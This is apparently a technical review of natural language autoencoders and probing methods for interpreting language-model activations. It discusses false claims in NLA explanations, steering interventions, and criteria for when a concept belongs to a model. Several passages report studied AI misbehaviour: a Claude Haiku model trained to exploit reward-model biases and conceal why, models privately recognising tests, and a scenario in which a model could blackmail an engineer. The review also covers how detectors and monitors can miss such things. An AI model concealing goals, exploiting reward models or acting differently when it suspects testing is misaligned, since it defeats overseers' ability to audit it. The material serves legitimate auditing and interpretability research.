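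Rewording the explanations would not reveal the swap. If the second reconstructor responds to meaning, "the writer is dissatisfied" will also produce (1, 0). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased real explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only a little. This is good evidence that the NLAs don't rely on a code hidden in the exact wording or word order. But paraphrasing or translating a false claim doesn't make it true, so the test doesn't show that the claims are right.

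A second, independently trained reconstructor would reveal the swap. If we give NLA 2's explanation "The writer is annoyed" to NLA 1's reconstructor, it produces (0, 1) instead of the true activation (1, 0), a squared error of 2. The average activation, (0.5, 0.5), is at a squared distance of 0.5 from each of these activations, so the FVE falls from 1 to 1 − 2/0.5 = −3.

In a real NLA, the initial training on Claude's summaries makes such a complete swap unlikely, because the summaries use "pleased" and "annoyed" in their normal sense. This training is less of a safeguard for claims that Claude could not check against the text, such as what the network will do with the information.

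### Identifying and characterising

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld base a general objection on the gap between rebuilding an activation and describing it. They distinguish the parts of an explanation that identify an activation from the parts that characterise its role. Their example is an explanation that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from those words alone. In that case, the score would stay the same if the claim about bad news were deleted, or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

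The characterising part may also affect the reconstruction, but then the score depends on whether the words move *ĥ* closer to *h*, and a false claim can do this as well as a true one. Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature they had identified as representing Texas with one for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This change would have been unlikely if the feature had not played the role they proposed.

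A deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests that reconstruction has some connection with truth. Removing a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to tell whether any individual claim was true. Removing a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than removing an unrelated one, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the score measures closeness. Closeness and truth often go together for claims about the input text, so the results fit both interpretations. The experiment did not include claims about what the model was doing with the text, which are the claims at issue.

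### One changed word

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well an NLA's reconstructor can distinguish an explanation from an altered version of it. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations between people and chatbots. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned several candidate explanations into activations, and the test selected the candidate whose activation was closest to the true one.

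The original explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. A separate language model also produced altered versions of the original by changing a single claim, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in an explanation of a conversation about trademark compliance. The original won 60.2% of comparisons against these versions. Only 35 conversations had usable altered versions, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is consistent with guessing.

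The geometry of the reconstructions helps explain this. The reconstructor's output was typically about 22° from the true activation, and changing one word moved that output by only 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. A 1.6° move at exactly a right angle would increase a 22° error by less than 0.06°. In the experiment, altering one claim increased the error by 0.06° on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78°. Harmless rewording therefore worsened the reconstruction score more than a false claim did.

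The comparison assumes that the original explanation is true, which Denamganaï acknowledges is a strong assumption. If the original claim was also false, we would not expect it to give a better reconstruction. This may have been common, because Lek and colleagues found that the text did not support more than 90% of the claims made by a released NLA for the same language model. Whether or not the original claim was true, the experiment shows that changing a specific claim hardly changes the score.

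### Words that only one reconstructor understands

Something close to the swapped labels occurs in small NLAs. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Dingeto trained these NLAs on stories and marketplace descriptions made from templates, so the true content of every text was known. To test whether a reconstruction depended on a claim, Dingeto changed only that claim and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

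In all five runs with standard training, the NLA developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. In one case, the wording was about a slot that came later in the text than the activation. The network had not yet processed that slot, so the activation could not have contained the information the explanation appeared to give.

Dingeto then gave the explanations to a separately trained reconstructor. For the slots with false but useful wording, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had affected the first reconstructor's output still affected the second's. The false wording was evidently useful only as a convention between two models that had trained together.

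Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from the explanations that the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B gave of web texts. Changing a claim noticeably affected the reconstruction in only about 2% of cases. The true share is probably higher, since the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to encode. But the reconstruction stayed accurate when the explanation was paraphrased and got much worse when the important words were hidden, so it seems to depend on the general subject of the text. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject, so the verbalizer may have invented details because the activation contained few of them.

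### How often explanations are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the input text. A substantial share were false, and this share changed little during training. Claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation gave the correct subject but mentioned a chronicle that was not in the passage.

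True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens, so the researchers recommend looking for themes that repeat across explanations. But repetition is not independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer writes all the explanations and may make the same plausible mistake each time.

Lek and colleagues measured the problem in four released NLAs for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and labeled each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported. Yet the explanations were very informative. Another language model, given only the explanation, picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

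A false detail in an explanation might still help with reconstruction. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but their surnames resemble the real one, so they may carry some information about it that the reconstructor can use.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no such increase for the Claude models. The difference may come from the models or from how each group identified claims. Neither measure covers claims about the model's internal processing, because a judge can compare an explanation only with the text.

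### Edits that change what the model writes

The best evidence that NLA explanations describe activations comes from interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written anything, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times.

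The researchers edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and the edited version through the reconstructor and calculated the difference:

Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

They then added Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's activation at that point. When Δ was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

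Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", Δ might have made that word more likely whatever the original activation represented. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed the explanation so that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward, and added the resulting Δ to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector of the same kind. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

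This kind of edit would reveal the swapped labels in the review example. For a favourable review, NLA 2 writes "The writer is annoyed". If we change "annoyed" to "pleased", NLA 2's reconstructor gives Δ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding this to the activation (1, 0) produces (0, 1), so the network treats the review as unfavourable, the opposite of what the edited words suggest. The results for "mouse" and "penalty" are therefore evidence that the NLA uses these words with roughly their ordinary meaning.

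Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited activations influence the output. They point out that the evidence comes from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score, which could have been equally high for a misleading word. They also question whether the NLA revealed the model's belief about rewards. The model might respond the same way if the activation represented the instructions in the prompt, or just a tendency to give even numbers.

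### What the transcripts did not show

NLAs have also helped auditors find facts missing from a model's written output. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the explanations even before the word "vodka". When they changed the drink to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, references to that language appeared in the explanations well before the model used it.

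The researchers suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but an answer left in its original language. The NLA didn't prove this, but it helped them decide where to look. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA.

A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An auditing language model had to discover that the behaviours came from Haiku's knowledge of the biases.

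Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show one of its odd behaviours and found an explanation that linked that behaviour to known biases of reward models. The NLA did not help auditors find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

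The text used to train the NLA did not mention the invented study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had already learned about the study, so it could have drawn the connection from that earlier training rather than from the activations. The activations also seem to have mattered, because an NLA for a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. This fits earlier research, which found the feature for reward-model bias before the middle of the network but not at later layers. Auditors can use the clue whichever model it came from, provided they check it.

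NLAs are also used to detect whether a model represents a situation as a test without saying so in its output. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one explanation referred to a test. The rates rose when they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rates or left them unchanged.

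These changes show that the NLA responds to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld argue that this could be artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief that a test is underway. The NLA can also miss cases. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned a possible test in its own writing more often than the NLA detected one.

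The usual advice is to treat NLA explanations as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that checking is hardest where auditors most need help, because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's suspicions or hidden goals. They propose publishing the two parts of an explanation separately, with characterising claims marked as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. An automatic check could edit one claim at a time. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support that claim. If it changes, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the output changes as expected from the claim. The check would need a carefully chosen threshold for "the same", because single-word changes moved the reconstruction very little in Denamganaï's experiment.

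### Rewarding information that the average leaves out

Lek and colleagues propose changing the reward because an ordinary reconstructor has to produce a single activation, even if the explanation fits several. Suppose four activations are equally likely, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two. The remaining two point in opposite directions, so any estimate of length one has an average squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation. The explanation therefore gets no reward, even though it halves the number of possibilities.

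Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. A noisy copy at (0.5, 0.5) is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the explanation "horizontal" excludes (0, 1), so the reconstructor can make a better estimate. The reward combines results at many noise levels, so it reflects the whole distribution of activations that fit the explanation, not just their average.

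The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that the same researchers trained. "False or unsupported" is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support. Accuracy is how often a language model correctly answers questions about the text, such as its topic or sentiment, using only the explanation.

| Language model | False or unsupported, ordinary (%) | False or unsupported, Flow-NLA (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, Flow-NLA (%) |
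|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims with little change in accuracy, and its explanations had fewer writing defects. But most of its claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording. In the review example, NLA 1 and NLA 2 would receive the same reward, since "annoyed" and "pleased" narrow the possibilities equally well in both.

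### Training the model so that a probe can check the claims

Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. During the model's training, it adds small linear predictors that must predict chosen facts from the model's activations, such as whether a certain word occurred in the text. Their errors count towards the model's training loss, which makes the model more likely to keep those facts in a form that a linear probe can decode. Researchers can then check an NLA's claims about those facts with a probe that took no part in the training.

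On the template texts, fresh probes decoded the chosen facts perfectly, and new NLAs stated almost all of them correctly. The private conventions did not appear in any run. Results were weaker on the pretrained Pythia-160M, where the new verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly 44% to 46% of the time, compared with close to zero without RECAP. A fresh probe separated the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

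The probe was also more robust than the reconstructor because it uses the activation directly, so editing the explanation can't change its output. Dingeto edited false explanations to maximize their reconstruction score, which removed about 87% of the penalty for the false claims. The probe still detected them with an AUROC of 0.95, while a probe on the model without RECAP performed at chance.

Using a fresh probe matters because the added predictors can achieve a low loss without making anything decodable. With 512 chosen words, most of which were absent from any given text, they did this by always predicting "absent". Giving the rare cases more weight fixed this. With 64 words and this correction, Pythia's ordinary language prediction loss rose by about 0.01 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

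RECAP requires someone to choose the facts in advance and supply a correct answer for each one during training. This is practical for words in a text, but not for a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion, because no correct answer is available to train on.

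## What would show that a concept belongs to the model?

The best evidence that a concept belongs to a model is that changing the part of an activation that a probe uses also changes the output as we would expect from the concept, including on inputs unlike the probe's training examples. Philosophers and computer scientists who have written about representation agree that decoding a concept is not enough, but disagree about what else to require and how simple the map from activations to concepts has to be.

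### Information, use and error

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argued in 2019 that decoding a property from activity in a brain region does not show that the region represents the property. A scanner and a statistical program can pick up a pattern that no other part of the brain responds to.

Under some theories of representation, much weaker evidence would be enough. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. If representation required nothing more, every decodable concept would be represented, including sentiment in a BERT with random weights. In the strict sense used by the philosopher Fred Dretske, information also can't be false, whereas a representation can be, as when a map shows a road in the wrong place.

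Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a model represents a property. In one invented example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to do so wrongly.

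The first condition is that the activation contains information about the property, which is met if the property can be decoded from it. The second is that the model uses this information. To show this, a researcher has to make the property harder to read from the activation, leave everything else in the activation unchanged, and find that the output gets worse.

Nobody knows how the later layers extract the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention counts only if it raises the entropy (uncertainty) of every successful and plausible probe's predictions. If a probe's probability for "noun" falls from 90% to 50%, for example, its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The predictions of probes for all other properties must stay nearly the same. Amnesic probing approximates the first requirement by repeatedly deleting directions, but deleting hundreds of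 them is unlikely to meet the second.

A probe should therefore do only what the later layers could do, which is a reason to limit its capacity even when it can't memorise anything. If a single linear layer follows, only linear probes qualify. In the middle of a large network, the later layers can compute a great deal, so this limit rules out few probes. Harding suggests using the simplest probes that reach a given level of success, and leaves the exact choice as an open problem.

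The third condition is that the activation could misrepresent the property. We can test this by moving the activation until the probes give the correct value and checking whether the model's output improves. If BERT mistakenly treats "waltzes" as a verb, moving the activation towards "noun" should make it accept the sentence. This can show whether a mistake is the model's or the probe's. If BERT already treats "waltzes" as a noun and only the probe labels it a verb, correcting the probe's answer won't improve BERT's output.

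*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third condition. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. Unlike Harding, it also does not define representation relative to a task.

Whether something counts as an error also depends on how we describe the network. Suppose a network compares pictures correctly except for one pair of different pictures, which it treats as the same. We could say that it represents sameness but gets one pair wrong, or that it represents "the same, or this particular pair", which fits the network perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that we can call something an error only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate description, perhaps because it is simpler.

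Harding also discusses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, in which the information must help explain a behaviour that learning or selection has made stable. On this view, a network with random weights would represent nothing about sentiment, even if a probe could predict sentiment accurately from its activations, because the network has no such behaviour to explain.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

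In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting an internal state of a language model as a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

| Condition | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Use settled, unambiguous statements |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording | Compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
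| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | Train on cities and test on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | Push a true statement's activation towards "false" and see whether related answers get worse |

In a hypothetical example of the last test, a user wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If the model uses its representation of "75 is bigger than 50", pushing that representation towards "false" should make the model recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one.

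A truth probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence because the test needs statements whose truth nobody disputes. On such statements, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with "believed by most Westerners", so accuracy can't show which of these the probe detects. Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be odd or even, so a coherent probe should label exactly one of those two claims true. But, as with CCS, properties other than truth can be coherent too.

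It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of a belief than one of grammar. If a researcher changes the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" instead of "are". A belief doesn't determine the output in this way. An honest model and a deceptive one would both perform better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

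Some of these conditions are partly for the researcher's convenience. A model trained on false texts might have reasonable false beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy over reasonableness because reasonableness is much harder to test. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and cite evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. A model that failed the uniformity test might still track truth in a different way for each kind of statement. The failure would show that the model lacks a single convenient representation of truth, but it wouldn't show that the concept came from the probe.

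### Which maps should count?

Whether a network represents a concept can depend entirely on which maps we allow. For example, the network in the interchange experiments decides whether two comparisons agree. Let *p* be +1 if the first pair of items matches and −1 if it doesn't, and define *q* the same way for the second pair. The correct answer is *r* = *p* × *q*, where +1 means they agree.

Network A stores *p* and *q* and multiplies them. Network B computes *r* directly from the four items, stores *p* and *r*, and outputs *r*. Does Network B represent *q*?

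A flexible probe can recover *q*, because *p* × *r* = *p* × *p* × *q* = *q*. We can also change each concept separately. Reversing the sign of *r* changes only *q*, and reversing the signs of both stored numbers changes only *p*. Each time, the output changes as it would in Network A. But if all combinations of *p* and *q* are equally common, a linear probe can only guess *q*, as in the earlier example with two independent entries. So both networks represent *q* if we allow any map, but only Network A does if the map must be linear.

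Geiger and colleagues define implementation in a way that makes this choice explicit. A network implements an algorithm if we can translate its activations reversibly into new variables and group those variables so that they behave like the algorithm's. Interventions must match as well:

translation of (the altered network's result) = result of the algorithm with the matching alteration

The definition depends on which translations are allowed. If any translation is allowed, the alignment theorem applies, and under its assumptions every algorithm that solves the task meets the definition. Geiger and colleagues accept this unrestricted version as a minimal definition, because the translation does let a researcher control the network. They restrict the translation when they want a good explanation.

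Their reason is that a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases. Suppose the task has used only shapes and faces, and the second pair is now two arrows, each pointing up or down. If Network A can recognise whether the arrows match, it only has to set *q* accordingly, and the multiplication works as before. Network B never computes *q* as a separate step, so we have no reason to expect it to handle arrows. The map that recovered *q* from Network B would therefore give a misleading prediction.

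This makes the restriction more principled than a preference for simple probes, but it gives no particular reason to choose linear maps. Geiger and colleagues cite some evidence for them. In a network trained on the comparison task, rotating the activations was enough to reveal the two separate comparisons. In another study, variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

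Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences are counterexamples, because they stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, which no linear map can separate. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because most of the searches they cite allowed only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

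### Simple maps and trivial world models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, restrict the map for a different reason. They imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and controls the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple function *g* turns its activation into, say, the robot's position on a floor plan:

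*g*(*h*) = φ(*w*)

Here *w* is the actual room, *h* is the activation produced by filming it, and φ reduces the room to the floor plan. Researchers must choose in advance which functions count as simple. If *g* were unrestricted, they could apply any function to the activation and call its output a world model.

The need to exclude trivial cases justifies restricting *g* but doesn't determine which restriction to choose. Linear functions, single neurons and small neural networks are all acceptable. The usual requirement for φ is that people can understand it, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg admit is vague. So the restriction is largely a convention. This is less of a problem than it might be, because they apply a comparable restriction to the input and the output.

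A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function can compute it from the network's input. Simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some geography, so decoding locations from a language model's activations doesn't show that its layers learned them. In the test on Pythia, for example, even random layers preserved much of the information about coordinates.

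A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can compute it from the output either. A network trained to classify sentiment has to represent sentiment somewhere, so finding it there is unsurprising. Sentiment would still belong to that network, because this condition only concerns whether the result is interesting.

A "causal" world model must predict some aspect of the output. For example, a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked sentiment. When researchers fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value it wrote negative text. The neuron predicts the tone of the text but not each character, so the world model is incomplete.

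A concept can also pass an intervention test without matching the network's intermediate steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a proposed algorithm with the network at every step. Functions similar to probes translate activations into the algorithm's symbols, and other functions translate the symbols back. Each step must match the network both on its own and combined with the steps before it, and replacing parts of the network with the algorithm must leave the output almost unchanged.

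Testing the whole sequence matters because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

### An explanation as a set of answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. A researcher chooses which questions matter, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation *e* is its average error:

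*L*(*e*) = average over the questions of *D*(the network's answer, the answer from *e*)

where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. Ordinary probe accuracy is one case, with linear probes as explanations and questions about which label goes with an activation. Interchange intervention accuracy is another, with questions about what the network will do after a swap.

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain direction is a network's representation of stripes. Predictions made using this direction are wrong 5% of the time about whether a new picture has stripes, and 45% of the time about whether a step along the direction will raise the zebra score. The overall error is 5% if only the first kind of prediction matters, and 25% if both matter equally. Whether the concept comes from the model or the probe then depends on how many kinds of prediction the explanation supports, and how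 accurate they are.

According to the paper, researchers can choose questions that favour their own explanation, and they should state that choice openly. If they allow only linear maps, readers should treat linearity as an assumption, not a finding.

Someone who believes that a network implements one particular algorithm can accept most of this but, according to the paper, still needs evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals. Networks A and B show why the choice of questions matters. The claim that *q* is a separate step correctly predicts the results of swaps in both networks, so distinguishing them requires other questions, such as how each network handles arrows.

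### The Othello network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between a new disc and another of their own, the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

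They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to under 2%, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. They also altered activations until the probe's output matched a different board, such as one with a disc flipped. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

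Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes were wrong on less than 1% of squares in later layers when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Before this, the network had seemed to store the board non-linearly.

| Player to move | Disc | Relative label |
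|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

Let *m* be +1 for a disc labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. A linear probe can't multiply *m* by *t*, just as it couldn't multiply *p* by *r* to recover *q* in Network B. The relative labels suit the network's task because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players.

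The linear probe had a high error because the researchers had labelled the squares black or white, not because the model lacked the board or stored it non-linearly. The more flexible probe could recover these colours by combining ownership with whose turn it was. It still relied on information about the board in the model, since it failed on the random network.

A researcher who tries enough relabellings may find some that a linear probe can predict by accident. The interventions guard against this, because simple additions along the directions for "mine" and "yours" also changed the predicted moves.

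| Condition | Evidence from the Othello network |
|---|---|
| Information | Probes read the board in new games |
| Use | Changing the board in the activation changes the predicted moves to match |
| Possible error | The activation can encode a different board from the one the moves produced |
| Uniformity | The direction for "mine" works on both players' turns, while the direction for "black" reverses each turn |
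| Learned | The same probes do badly on a random network |
| Emergent | The list of legal moves doesn't reveal the colour of every disc |
| Predicts new behaviour | Only partly |

A linear probe can easily tell which squares are occupied from the list of moves. Apart from the four central squares, which are filled at the start, a square is occupied exactly when someone has played there. Decoding the colours of the discs is stronger evidence of learning, because the colours depend on which discs have flipped.

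The evidence on error is also incomplete. The interventions show that the network will act on a wrong board if researchers put one in its activations. Harding's test would start with a mistake the network makes on its own, such as an illegal move, and check whether correcting the board in the activations fixes the mistake.

The last row needs the most caution. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite careful studies suggesting that the network also uses various brittle rules of thumb. The board therefore explains only part of the network's behaviour and may not predict its moves in unusual positions.

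### Explanation and detection

A probe used as an alarm has to meet fewer conditions than one used to explain the model. Like the detector for hidden harmful behaviour, it can rely on a correlate of what it is meant to detect, as long as it predicts reliably on the inputs it will encounter.

Reliability on new inputs is still a hard requirement to meet. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Their datasets contained statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that accuracy on a dataset of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negations, even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences. A probe that fails this way can't be relied on to monitor a model or to explain it.

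A detector's false alarm rate also matters. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. An intervention showing that the model uses the detector's direction would not change these numbers.

When researchers can't test a probe on the cases they want it to detect, it matters whether the model uses what the probe reads. A probe that reads something the model relies on to produce the behaviour is more likely to keep working when the wording or topic changes than one that reads a correlate, because the correlation may disappear. Researchers also need evidence that the model uses what the probe reads if they want to stop the behaviour by editing the activation, because removing a correlate could stop the probe from detecting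 the behaviour while leaving the behaviour unchanged.
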